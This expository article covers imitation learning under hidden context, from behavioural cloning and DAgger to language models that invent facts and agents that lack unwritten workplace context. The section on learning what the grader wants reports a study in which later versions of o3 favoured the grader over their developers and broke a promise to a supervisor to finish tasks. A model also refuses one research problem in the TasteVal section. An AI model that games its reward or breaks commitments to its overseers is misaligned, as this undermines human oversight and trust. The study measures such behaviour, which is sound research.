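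A clone that matches the expert's frequencies chooses A 80 percent of the time, at random. It is right if it chooses A when A is right, or B when B is right:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

An imitator that always chooses A scores 0.80, leaving an imitation gap of 0.20. An imitator that reproduces the expert's mix of choices does worse, with a gap of 0.32. More recordings would not help either imitator, since they would only make the 80 percent estimate more precise.

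In the flight simulator, removing a pilot's variation helped because much of it came from lapses of attention. Removing the variation helps here too, even though this expert's variation came from skill. The record of choices looks the same in both cases.

Always taking the most common action is an imitator's best strategy only if the two mistakes are equally bad. Suppose A means driving on and B means braking, and the imitator loses 10 points for failing to brake and 1 point for braking needlessly.

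| | Correct | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 100% | 0 |
| Clone that matches the frequencies | 68% | 1.76 |
| Always drive on | 80% | 2.00 |
| Always brake | 20% | 0.80 |

Without the cue, the best policy is now to brake every time, even though the expert brakes only a fifth of the time. An imitator could not learn this from recordings of an expert who makes no mistakes, because the recordings don't show how bad each mistake would be.

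If the action is a quantity, such as speed, the imitator may learn an average. Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash (2023), in *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations*, describe a driver who follows a speed limit that the record omits. An imitator that learned the driver's average speed could crash on winding roads and cause jams on motorways. But in heavy traffic the driver's speed does not depend on the limit, so the imitator does not need to know it.

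### Ten decisions in a row

Now suppose the expert makes ten choices, and the same action, equally likely to be A or B, is right all ten times. Only the expert knows beforehand which action is right, but everyone can see after each choice whether it was right. The expert scores 10, and each recording shows either ten As or ten Bs.

A clone can learn from these recordings that the expert's first action is A half the time and that the expert always repeats the previous action after that. So the clone guesses the first action and then repeats its guess. It gets all ten actions right half the time and none right the other half, for an average of five.

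An agent that uses the feedback also has to guess at first, but it switches if the guess was wrong. It averages 0.5 on the first choice and gets the other nine right, for a total of 9.5. Over 1,000 choices, the agent would average 999.5 and the clone 500.

The clone receives the same feedback as the agent. But the expert's choices always succeeded, so the recordings never show what to do after a failure, and they fit "repeat what you did" just as well as "repeat what worked". Recordings of a very steady pilot similarly contain few recoveries.

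Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, describe the underlying error as treating one's own action as evidence of what an informed expert knew. An expert's choice of A is excellent evidence that A is right. A clone trained to predict the expert's next move from the moves so far treats its own choice of A the same way, even when it chose A at random and the choice is no evidence at all.

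Their main simulation has five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. The expert knows which machine is best and plays it 60 percent of the time, and each of the others 10 percent.

Suppose the clone plays machine 3 and wins nothing. An expert is six times as likely to play a machine if it is the best one, so a clone that mistakes its own move for an expert's multiplies by six the odds that machine 3, rather than any given other machine, is the best. The loss alone should cut those odds to a third, because the best machine fails 25 percent of the time and the others fail 75 percent. Together, the two updates double the clone's odds on machine 3 after a loss.

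In one of the three runs Ortega and colleagues show, the clone played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times, although machine 1 was the best. In another run it settled mostly on machine 2, and in the third it found machine 1. To correct this, the clone must leave out the factor of six and update only on the results of an action, not on having taken it. With this change, it ended on machine 1 in all three runs. The researchers think the same error can lead a language model to build on facts it has invented.

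The error does less harm when the clone's observations are informative enough to outweigh it. But when Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) ran a version of the problem for 2,000 rounds in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, a small change in the reliability of the expert or the feedback could take the clone from performing as well as the expert to picking one machine at random and staying with it. The clone coped with a wider range of conditions when the expert made more mistakes, because the expert's record then looked more like the clone's own play.

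### When the gap can close

Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, give a test for a single decision. In their example, drones film a motorway from above but can't see the tail lights that a driver watches on the car in front. In their model the driver always scores 1, while a clone that perfectly reproduces how often the driver accelerates in each recorded situation scores 0.5.

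The imitator passes the test only if it can observe something that accounts for every link between the expert's action and the result other than the action's own effect. The driving example fails because the tail light both influences the driver and determines which action is right, and nothing in the footage can replace it. Leaving it out would do no harm if it influenced the driver but had no bearing on which action was right.

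Given a diagram of what affects what, passing the test is necessary and sufficient to guarantee that imitation will work. If the test fails, imitation may still work in a particular case, depending on the actual probabilities. The larger difficulty is that someone has to supply the diagram, because two situations can produce identical recordings even though imitation works in only one of them.

Kumor and colleagues extend the test to several decisions in a row. They find that a later decision can sometimes make up for an earlier one that the imitator could not copy.

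In the ten-choice example, the imitator lacks the context at first and then acquires it. Swamy and colleagues measure progress in such cases by the average imitation gap:

average gap = (expert's total score − imitator's total score) ÷ number of decisions

For the agent that uses feedback, this is 0.05 after ten choices and 0.0005 after 1,000, while for the clone it stays at 0.5. They prove that the average gap can shrink to zero if the context stays the same throughout, the history eventually reveals it, and early mistakes do not ruin what follows. The imitator also has to practise, so that its training includes the consequences of its own actions. It can practise with an expert to consult, or by trying things in the environment or a simulator. Training on recordings alone does not guarantee that the gap will shrink, and in some problems early mistakes reduce the clone's performance for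 the whole task.

One experiment used a simulated running robot with a target speed that only the expert knew. The imitator could see whether it was running too fast or too slowly, so a few steps of history should have helped. But a clone, trained only on recordings of the expert, ran worse when it was given the last five steps. An imitator that had practised with expert corrections showed no such sharp decline.

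A horn does not meet these conditions because it sounds only briefly. By the time the history shows that a horn sounded, the driver should already have braked.

*On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues, 2021) studies a case that looks easier, in which the record omits the context but the imitator can see it when it acts. Suppose a doctor's records show that 70 percent of patients received drug A and 30 percent drug B, but not which of two types each patient was. The imitator will know each new patient's type. Drug A was probably for whichever type made up 70 percent of the doctor's patients. But if nobody knows which type that was, and nothing else in the records reveals patients' types, the records fit both possibilities equally well. An imitator that picks the wrong one will give every patient the wrong drug.

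Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that demonstrations alone are useless in this sense when the context affects which actions are good but not what happens next, and the mix of contexts may have changed by any amount. Imitation becomes feasible if the context does not affect which outcomes count as good and the demonstrations include every context the imitator will meet. If the imitator can find out how well its own actions score, it can also use the demonstrations to learn faster without relying on them to identify the right action.

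### Copying the brake light

An imitator can also fail when the expert's cue is in the recorded data. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) imagine a system that learns to drive from a camera showing both the road and the dashboard. A lamp on the dashboard lights up whenever the driver brakes. Since braking lasts for many frames, a lit lamp in one frame reliably predicts braking in the next, and the system learns to brake when the lamp is on. On the road, it never starts braking, because the lamp lights up only after it brakes. If the dashboard is covered during training, the same system learns to watch for pedestrians and drives well.

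This is *causal confusion*, in which the clone copies something correlated with the expert's action instead of the action's cause. Here extra information makes the imitator worse. De Haan and colleagues offer evidence from a more realistic setting by reproducing results from Wang and colleagues, who trained two clones to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Only one received the car's recent path.

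| | With recent path | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recorded driving | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The clone with more information predicted the expert's actions better but drove worse. Developers usually judge a clone by how well it predicts expert actions that they held back from training. By that measure, they would have chosen the clone with almost twice as many collisions.

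The misleading correlate is often the expert's previous action, and *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls the imitator's reliance on it the copycat problem. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists other forms, including cars that learn to stay stopped because their own speed is zero, and robots that act on the camera's viewpoint and ignore their instructions. It points out that each form has so far needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that a fix for one works on another.

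An imitator may need history to infer the hidden context, but that history also contains previous actions, which the imitator is liable to copy.

### Expert corrections on the learner's own attempts

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed the best-known remedy, DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

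1. Train a clone on recordings of the expert.
2. Let the clone act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the earlier data, train a new clone on all of it, and repeat.

DAgger is designed to stop errors from compounding, which can happen when a cloned autopilot strays from the recorded flights. Suppose a clone makes a mistake with probability ε in the situations that the expert encounters. Over *T* decisions, its total penalty can exceed the expert's by as much as *T*²ε. With DAgger the excess is at most about *uT*ε, where *u* is the most that one mistake can add to the penalty if the expert takes over afterwards. For 100 decisions, an error rate of one in 1,000 and *u* equal to 1, the limits are 10 for the clone and about 0.1 for DAgger.

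The comparison slightly favors DAgger, because its ε is the error rate in the learner's own situations, which may be harder. If a single mistake can ruin the rest of the task, *u* can be as large as *T*, and DAgger's advantage disappears.

DAgger also helps with some kinds of hidden context. In the ten-choice example, the clone sometimes chooses A when B is right, and the expert then says "B". This adds to the data a case where the previous action failed and the right response was to switch. Ortega and colleagues argue that when context is hidden, the clone needs such answers from the expert, no matter how many demonstrations it has or how powerful the model is.

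In the one-choice example, DAgger doesn't help. The expert still answers A 80 percent of the time and B 20 percent of the time, and the imitator still lacks the information that determines which.

A fully informed expert also has no reason to demonstrate how to find things out. A driver who can hear the horn may not bother to check the mirror, so neither the recordings nor the corrections will teach a deaf imitator to check it. Two robotics papers address this by changing the information available to the teacher or the student. *Racing the Clock* (2026) observes that a high-performing expert may not be the best teacher for a student with partial information. It compares lessons from a planner that is given an object's location with lessons from one that has to search the rooms under uncertainty. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter*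 (2026) gives the robot a plan before it starts, because situations that look identical to the robot can require different actions.

### Finding the right cues with fewer questions

DAgger can take a lot of the expert's time, so de Haan and colleagues tried to ask only the questions that would expose causal confusion. They trained one network that could act on any selection of its inputs, such as the pedestrian without the lamp or the lamp without the pedestrian. They then asked the expert about the situations where the network's actions varied most from one selection to another. An expert who sees a lit lamp and an empty road will not brake, which rules out the lamp as the reason for braking.

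In two simple control tasks, a small number of questions improved the clone. DAgger needed hundreds of questions to reach similar scores in one task and tens of thousands in the other. The questions did not help in three Atari games, where trying out different selections of cues and comparing the scores worked better. The researchers had planted the misleading cue themselves, by displaying the previous action on the screen, so the tests were easier than real driving. The method also needs inputs that separate the cues cleanly, which a raw camera image does not provide.

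If a causal diagram is available, researchers can use it to remove the misleading inputs before training. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, simulated a four-legged robot crossing a maze in a wind that also disturbed its compass. An eastward gust, for instance, could make the compass point east and the expert turn right, so an ordinary imitator could learn to turn right whenever the compass pointed east. After the wind changed, all four ordinary methods failed on every run. In similar mazes with a humanoid robot and earth tremors, the best of them succeeded 5.4 percent of the time.

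The new methods used the diagram to exclude the compass or its equivalent, and averaged about 90 percent of the expert's success rate. In the larger of the four-legged robot's mazes, one of them reached the goal 58.9 percent of the time, compared with 55.9 percent for the expert. Before the wind changed, the ordinary imitators scored about as well as the others, so tests under the original conditions would not have revealed the fault. The result depends on having the right diagram, which the researchers had because they built the mazes.

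Sometimes an imitator has only a fixed set of recordings, with neither a simulator nor the expert available. For this case, Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, separate what the expert knew from noise that nobody saw. In their airline pricing example, staff know about seasonal demand and coming events, which the data omit. Operating costs also affect the final price, but the staff don't know them when they set the profit margin. An imitator should try to infer demand and events from past prices and avoid copying the effects of operating costs.

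The method learns from the part of the history that is too old for the current noise to have affected it. This works if the noise adds to the action the expert intended and dies out within a known number of steps. Under these assumptions, Shao and colleagues prove a limit on the imitation gap. The longer the noise lasts, the older the records the method must use, and the less information they contain about the present.

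### Corrections for language-model agents

Researchers have recently adapted DAgger to language-model agents, which carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025), Lauffer, Deng and colleagues let a small model begin repairing a software fault, then handed the task to a stronger model at a random point in the first 30 turns. In one example, the small model failed to find the fault in 29 turns, and the stronger model then found and fixed it. The researchers trained the small model on the stronger model's turns, using only the attempts that passed the software's tests.

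On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software faults, this improved on ordinary imitation by a relative 14 and 13 percent for models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) stayed closer to the original algorithm in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*. On each turn, one of the two models, chosen at random, acted, and the stronger one supplied an answer for every turn. Their agents with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters solved 27.3 and 29.8 percent of the faults, 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points more than the best competing training method.

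The stronger model can also be wrong, and *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) objects that DAgger trusts its teacher completely. Both software experiments also gave the teacher and the student the same task history. The gains are good evidence that an agent benefits from learning to recover from its own mistakes, but the experiments didn't test whether corrections can make up for hidden context. If a programmer had chosen a repair because of a conversation neither model saw, the stronger model's corrections wouldn't reflect that conversation either.

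## Written text that leaves out the thinking: language models trained on what people published

Language models learn mostly from text whose writers usually knew more than they wrote down. During training, a model receives the beginning of a document and gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability. The training program then adjusts the model to give more probability to the token the writer used. This is behavioural cloning on a huge scale, where the text so far is the recorded situation and the next token is the expert's action. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) call imitation learning the dominant way of understanding how language models learn.

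Writers leave out at least three things that an imitator may need:

- **Facts they had at hand.** A biographer gives a poet's year of birth with the parish register open on the desk. The reader gets the year but not the register.
- **The search.** A mathematician spends a month on ideas that fail, then publishes a half-page proof.
- **Shared background.** A recipe doesn't tell the cook to take the wrapper off the butter.

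### Stating a year without the register

The AI researcher Leo Gao, in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* (2021), argued that the first omission teaches a model to assert things it doesn't know. Suppose a model must complete "The poet was born in" and assigns a probability of 60 percent to 1861, 30 percent to 1862 and 10 percent to 1863. Writers have usually checked the year before including such a sentence, so they state it without hedging. A perfect imitator picks each year with the probability it assigned, like the clone in the one-choice example, and also states its pick without hedging. If those probabilities are accurate, it is right 46 percent of the time.

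Gao puts this in a formula, where *x* is the text and *h* is whatever the writer knew but left out:

P(x) = sum over every possible h of P(x given h) × P(h)

Reproducing the left side is equivalent to picking a value of *h* at random and then writing as if one had observed it. The clone in the ten-choice example did much the same when it guessed its first action and then repeated it.

Gao points out that this failure is silent. If the developers forget to supply something the writer knew, the model fills the gap and continues. It also learns to ask questions only as often as the writers did, although it may need to ask more. A model with more knowledge than the writers may collect information it doesn't need. Even with the same information, a model that is worse at mental arithmetic than the people it copies will use a calculator too rarely.

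John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, discussed the problem in a 2023 talk on reinforcement learning and truthfulness, which The Decoder reported. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, credit him with a version of the argument about supervised fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, developers take a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and train it on example answers. Because every example contains an answer, whether or not the base model had learned the facts in it, the model learns to answer even when it doesn't know.

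### Testing the argument

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, found that when a model invented an answer, the answer tended to resemble the responses in the training examples that went beyond the model's knowledge. Changing those responses, for instance to "I don't know", changed how the model answered other questions beyond its knowledge.

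Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, varied the share of unfamiliar facts in the training data. They first put each question to a Google model many times, and counted a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. During fine-tuning, the model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. As it learned them, it did worse on other questions:

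accuracy in percent = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

*K* and *U* are the known and unknown examples the model had learned so far, each as a share of the whole training set. A copy trained to the end on unknown facts alone correctly answered 55.8 percent of the questions the base model had found easiest, compared with 98.4 percent for a copy trained on well-known facts. Stopping training early avoided most of the damage, because by then the model had learned few of the unknown facts.

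But Gao predicted that a model would guess when it lacked information, and these models were getting things wrong that they had previously got right. To find the cause, Kaplan and colleagues taught a small model up to a million invented facts about which country a place is in. Some of the places had names assembled from real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If the model were just learning to answer whether or not it had the information, both kinds of name should do similar harm. With a million facts, the realistic names lowered accuracy on real facts by 39 percentage points, while the codes never lowered it by more than about 4. After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, the model was liable to place Milan in Greece too.

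Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with similar ones already stored, which convincingly explains why models lose facts they once had. But the researchers counted only errors on questions the model could answer before fine-tuning, so their result doesn't show whether the model also learns from fine-tuning to guess about things it never knew.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, come closer to testing that. They took answers that volunteers had written for training chatbots, split them into claims, and asked a base model about each factual claim in five differently worded questions. The model could not consistently recall about a fifth of the claims, which gives a rough idea of how much the volunteers knew that the model did not.

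The researchers then trained three copies of the model, each on a different version of these answers. One version kept only factual claims the model could recall, another kept equal numbers of known and unknown claims, and the third kept only unknown claims. Each version contained 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. They asked each copy for biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia.

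| Known share of factual claims in training | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

All three copies trained on the same number of refusals, but only the one whose training answers stayed within its knowledge refused often. This is good evidence for Gao's argument, though it comes from one model and one set of answers. However, the most cautious copy also made the fewest correct claims. In a related test, most of the cautious model's refusals concerned subjects on which an ordinarily trained model invented facts, but it also sometimes declined to describe well-known subjects.

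Imitating better-informed writers is one reason language models invent facts, but it is not the only one. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites a proof by Kalai and Vempala that even a well-calibrated language model will invent some facts of certain kinds.

### The month before the half-page proof

Removing claims from an answer does not restore the search that produced it. Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* that models trained on worked solutions struggled with hard mathematics because those solutions leave out the search. The textbook solution to an easy algebra problem shows more or less what a person does to solve it, but the solution to a hard problem shows only what the person had found by the end.

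Their example is the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad. A line passes through one of a finite set of points, no three of which lie on the same line. It turns clockwise about that point until it meets another, then turns about the new point, and so on forever. Can we choose the starting point and the line's initial direction so that the line turns about every point infinitely often?

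The solution starts with a line that has roughly half the points on each side, and this split stays the same as the line turns. Every other point also has a line through it with the same split. At some stage the turning line must be parallel to this second line, and since both divide the points the same way, they must then be the same line. The turning line therefore reaches every point repeatedly.

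The proof needs no advanced mathematics, but few contestants found it. Many tried standard tools such as the convex hull, the outline around the outermost points, and made no progress. Those who succeeded experimented with diagrams. The first step looks arbitrary until the reader has seen the rest, so only someone who has already solved the problem can write the solution from start to finish. Xiang and colleagues note that the solution is easy to find online, but hardly any discussion explains why the usual approaches fail.

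They write the process as

question → z₁ → … → z_K → (solution steps, answer)

where each *z* is a thought that the writer left out. A *chain of thought* is reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, and Xiang and colleagues call the missing *z*s the "Meta Chain-of-Thought". A model that trains on the question and the finished solution has to learn to jump from one to the other.

In one experiment, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on worked solutions until it solved about 40 percent of a set of competition problems at the first attempt. When it made 64 attempts at each problem, it solved close to 85 percent of them at least once. So the model could often produce a correct solution, but it needed some way to search for it and recognise it. They also cite figures showing that older models wrote solutions about as long as people's. OpenAI's o1 models, from 2024, did so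 on easy problems but wrote far more on hard ones, where their lead was generally larger. This is what we would expect if o1 was carrying out the search that textbooks omit, although length alone can't prove it.

### Having a model write the missing thoughts

A model may be able to infer the thinking that a text leaves out. In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) split mathematical web pages into passages of about eight sentences and asked GPT-4o-mini to supply the reasoning and background knowledge that the writer had left out of each one. On a page about a statistical method, for instance, the writer had said that the data must first be centred on zero, and GPT-4o-mini explained what goes wrong if they aren't.

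The researchers then trained a much smaller model, with 1.1 billion parameters, on the passages and thoughts together. Sometimes the thought came before its passage, so the model learned to use thoughts to predict text, and sometimes it came after, so the model learned to infer thoughts from text. They compared this with several other methods that used the same amount of training.

| Training text | Competition problems solved (MATH) | School word problems solved (GSM8K) |
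|---|---|---|
| Original pages, repeated | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| Over 16 times as much original text, no repeats | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini's paraphrases | 11.1% | 12.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini's paraphrases with reasoning added | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| Original pages with inferred thoughts | 25.4% | 33.6% |

GPT-4o-mini was far better at mathematics than the small model, so its additions may have taught mathematics as well as recovering writers' thoughts. The fourth row controls for this, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the reasoning there too. On the competition problems, that reasoning accounts for about 14 points of the 20-point gain over the repeated pages. The other 6 points came from the new method, which kept each thought separate from the passage it explained.

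Ruan and colleagues also had the small model write most of the thoughts itself, after a short period of training on GPT-4o-mini's. It wrote four candidates for each passage, and the program chose one at random, favouring those with a high weight:

weight = P(thought and passage together) ÷ P(thought, given the passage)

A thought gets a high weight if it is simple and makes the passage easy to predict, and a lower weight if the model would readily have written it anyway. A new model trained on the chosen thoughts then wrote better ones for the next round. Scores on the competition problems rose for three rounds. Scores on the school problems fell over successive rounds when the model had only a few examples, but they did not fall when it was first trained further on such problems.

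Nobody checked whether the inferred thoughts were the ones the writers had. This may hardly matter for mathematics, since a valid derivation is useful whether or not the author used it. It matters more when the writer relied on a private fact. Suppose a phone call led the writer of a report to recommend delaying a product. The inferred thought "the supplier went bankrupt" makes that recommendation easy to predict, so it could get a high weight even if the call was about something else.

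### Rewarding the answer and leaving the route open

Researchers can also let a model find its own way to an answer, without a record of how an expert reached it. In *outcome-based reinforcement learning*, the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the best-known early demonstration in January 2025, in its paper on the model DeepSeek-R1. Its researchers rewarded a base model for correct answers and for following a set format, without first training it on worked reasoning. This version, R1-Zero, went from solving about 16 percent of the problems on a 2024 American mathematics competition at the first attempt to solving over 70 percent. Its answers grew longer, and it began revisiting earlier steps and trying other approaches.

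R1-Zero's searching built on what its base model could already do. The web text that the base model was trained on probably included many people thinking aloud, for instance in forums. The reward can also strengthen only what the model already does occasionally, because if every attempt fails, there is nothing to reinforce. If the model finds a right answer even once in 64 attempts, the training has a success to reinforce.

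Rewards can also reduce invented facts, as Gao suggested, but only if the scoring makes a wrong answer worse than no answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer loses *c* points. A model that is right with probability *p* gains by answering only if

p > c ÷ (1 + c)

If there is no penalty for wrong answers, even a wild guess is worth making. If each wrong answer loses 3 points, the model should answer only when it is at least 75 percent sure, and should decline to give the poet's birth year.

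Becker and colleagues measured the effect of rewards on OLMo 3, a model whose developers published a version from each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the model declined 9 of 500 requests for biographies, and Wikipedia supported 30.7 percent of the claims in the biographies it wrote. After training on which of two answers was preferable, it declined 200 requests, and the share of supported claims rose to 45.7 percent. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards raised those figures to 229 and 51.8 percent. Rewarding results therefore helped, but most of the improvement came from the preference training.

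### Choosing experiments better than the experts

Mathematics suits this kind of training because a program can check the answer. Choosing which experiment to run next seems to rely more on tacit knowledge. Researchers tend to learn how to choose by working alongside others, and published papers seldom explain the choice. *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) describes a related skill, judging which untested ideas deserve pursuit, as "never successfully articulated, taught, or automated".

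*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data, and kept them private so that no model could have read a solution. The model under test described each experiment in words. Another model, which was the same for every test, wrote the code, ran it and reported the results, so better programming ability gave no advantage.

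Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 people with research experience directly related to the problems. Each first spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field, then worked with the same coding model and the same budget of 40 hours on one graphics processor. At least two experts tried each problem, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison:

compute multiplier = processor time the expert needed for a given score ÷ processor time the model needed for that score

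If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score and the model took 20 to reach the same score, the multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight problems, but leaving that problem out for everyone hardly changed its result. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs, including their pay.

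This is strong evidence that a model can do well at a supposedly tacit skill without anyone having extracted the experts' cues, but it doesn't mean the model uses the same cues. Biederman and Shiffrar could tell that their novices had started judging chicks as professionals do because the two groups made the same mistakes. Jaffe and Sherburn compared scores instead, and the transcripts they read suggest that models and experts worked differently. In the strongest human attempts, the experts began by measuring how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check a result, even though anybody could write that habit down.

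The models also won without inventing anything. An AI reviewer classified 540 of their chosen solutions and found no component that was new to the literature. The experts' solutions had none either, with 72 percent combining known methods, 20 percent tuning a known recipe and 8 percent altering a known component.

It is less clear how the models acquired the skill. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest it may be a by-product of general improvement, so TasteVal does not isolate the effect of outcome-based reinforcement learning. TasteVal also does not test the choice of problem, where models may be weaker. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60 percent of the 92 pairs, while the researchers agreed with one another about 77 percent of the time. The benchmark scores agreement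 with people's preferences, not with what the research went on to find, so a model with better judgement than theirs would also lose marks when it disagreed with them.

### Learning what the grader wants

A model trained with rewards may learn either to do the task or to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Developers can't tell which it has learned as long as the grader rewards what they intended. The data for De Haan's driving clone had the same ambiguity, because braking coincided with both pedestrians and the dashboard lamp.

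Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the grader's influence on a model from that of users. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one programming style and users preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. They then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks. If each copy used the style that the grader preferred in its documents, the model was responding more to the grader than to users.

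They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. On average, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. The same method worked for honesty. In one task, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the job.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
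|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

OpenAI's leadership supposedly wanted the opposite of the grader in each case, so the later version mostly ignored its developers' wishes. These figures don't describe the o3 that the public used, and the trend was stronger on some tasks than on others. Still, the model learned to use a cue because it helped earn rewards, even though no expert had demonstrated that cue and no developer wanted the model to use it.

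### Background that nobody writes down

A model can't learn a preference from a reward if the grader doesn't check for it, and people leave many preferences unstated because everyone around them shares them. The methods so far differ in how much of this omission and the other two they can repair.

| Method | Facts the writer had | The search | Shared background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train only on claims the model can recall | Discourages guessing, but doesn't supply the fact | No | No |
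| Have a model infer the missing thoughts | Only if other texts contain the fact; may invent it otherwise | Yes, at least in mathematics | Only what someone has explained elsewhere |
| Reward results | Can teach the model to decline, if wrong answers cost enough | Yes, if a program can check the result and the model sometimes succeeds | Only what affects the reward |

The evidence on shared background is the thinnest, partly because it is difficult to test for something nobody has written down. Jaffe and Sherburn came close by rewriting four of their problems so that the model could not see how they would score its work. Real research is often like this, since researchers have to judge their own progress. The multiplier for Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop could be due to chance, and the comparison put the model at a disadvantage because the experts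 had been able to see the scoring.

Opus 5.0 guessed what the hidden test might contain and built its own version from public data. The older Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data as a test instead, and the results often predicted the real scores poorly. Opus 5.0's approach depends on public data that resembles the hidden test, and there may be none when the missing background is the custom of a single workplace. The model would then have to ask someone, but a model that only imitates text will ask about as often as the people who wrote it, who already knew the custom.

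## Agents in offices and software projects: measuring the cost of unwritten context

A language-model agent that works for a company usually knows less about the job than the people around it. Some of what it lacks is written down, perhaps in an email or a handbook, and a search or a longer prompt can supply it. The rest is only in people's heads, so the agent has to ask someone or work it out from what people do. Few studies measure the two separately, so the meaning of a result depends on how the researchers removed the context.

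### Shorter instructions for the same job

OpenAI has tested how models perform with less written context. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to turn their own work into tasks for AI models. The full set has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and the average task takes an expert about seven hours. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared unlabelled work by models and people. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human's work 47.6 percent of the time.

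The prompts contained the full context of each task, which workers often have to find out for themselves. The researchers also left out tasks that needed extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software or communication with other people. The 47.6 percent figure therefore applies to office work with most of the difficulty of unwritten context removed.

In a further experiment, the researchers restored some of that difficulty by cutting the prompts to an average of 42 percent of their original length. They removed details such as where to find data in the reference files, how to approach the problem, and how to format the result. Expert graders found that GPT-5 did worse with the shorter prompts, and the researchers report that it struggled to work out the context.

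The researchers deleted the missing context from the prompts, so all of it had once been written down. GPT-5 could have recovered some of it by reading the files more carefully, but it could only guess at a client's preferred layout. The experiment doesn't show which kind of missing context mattered more. It also didn't test people working from the short prompts, who might have struggled too.

### Outsiders and insiders on the same repairs

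METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has some evidence on how much people struggle when context is unwritten. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) describes a small study of real issues (requests to fix or add something) from one of METR's own software projects. The project's maintainers resolved the issues as part of their normal work. METR then gave the same issues to skilled outside contractors and to three models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1.

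Maintainers scored the results as if deciding whether to merge them into the project. A score of 1 meant the code could be merged as it was, 0.75 that it had trivial flaws, 0.25 that it needed minor changes first, and 0 that it needed fundamental rework.

| Task | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Contractor's score | Best model's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a missing-file error | 5 min | 81 min | 1.0 | 0.875 |
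| Change a statistical resampling step | 20 min | 113 min | 0.25 | 0 |
| Half of a two-part issue (contractor had a slight variant) | 5 min | 69 min | 1.0 | 1.0 |
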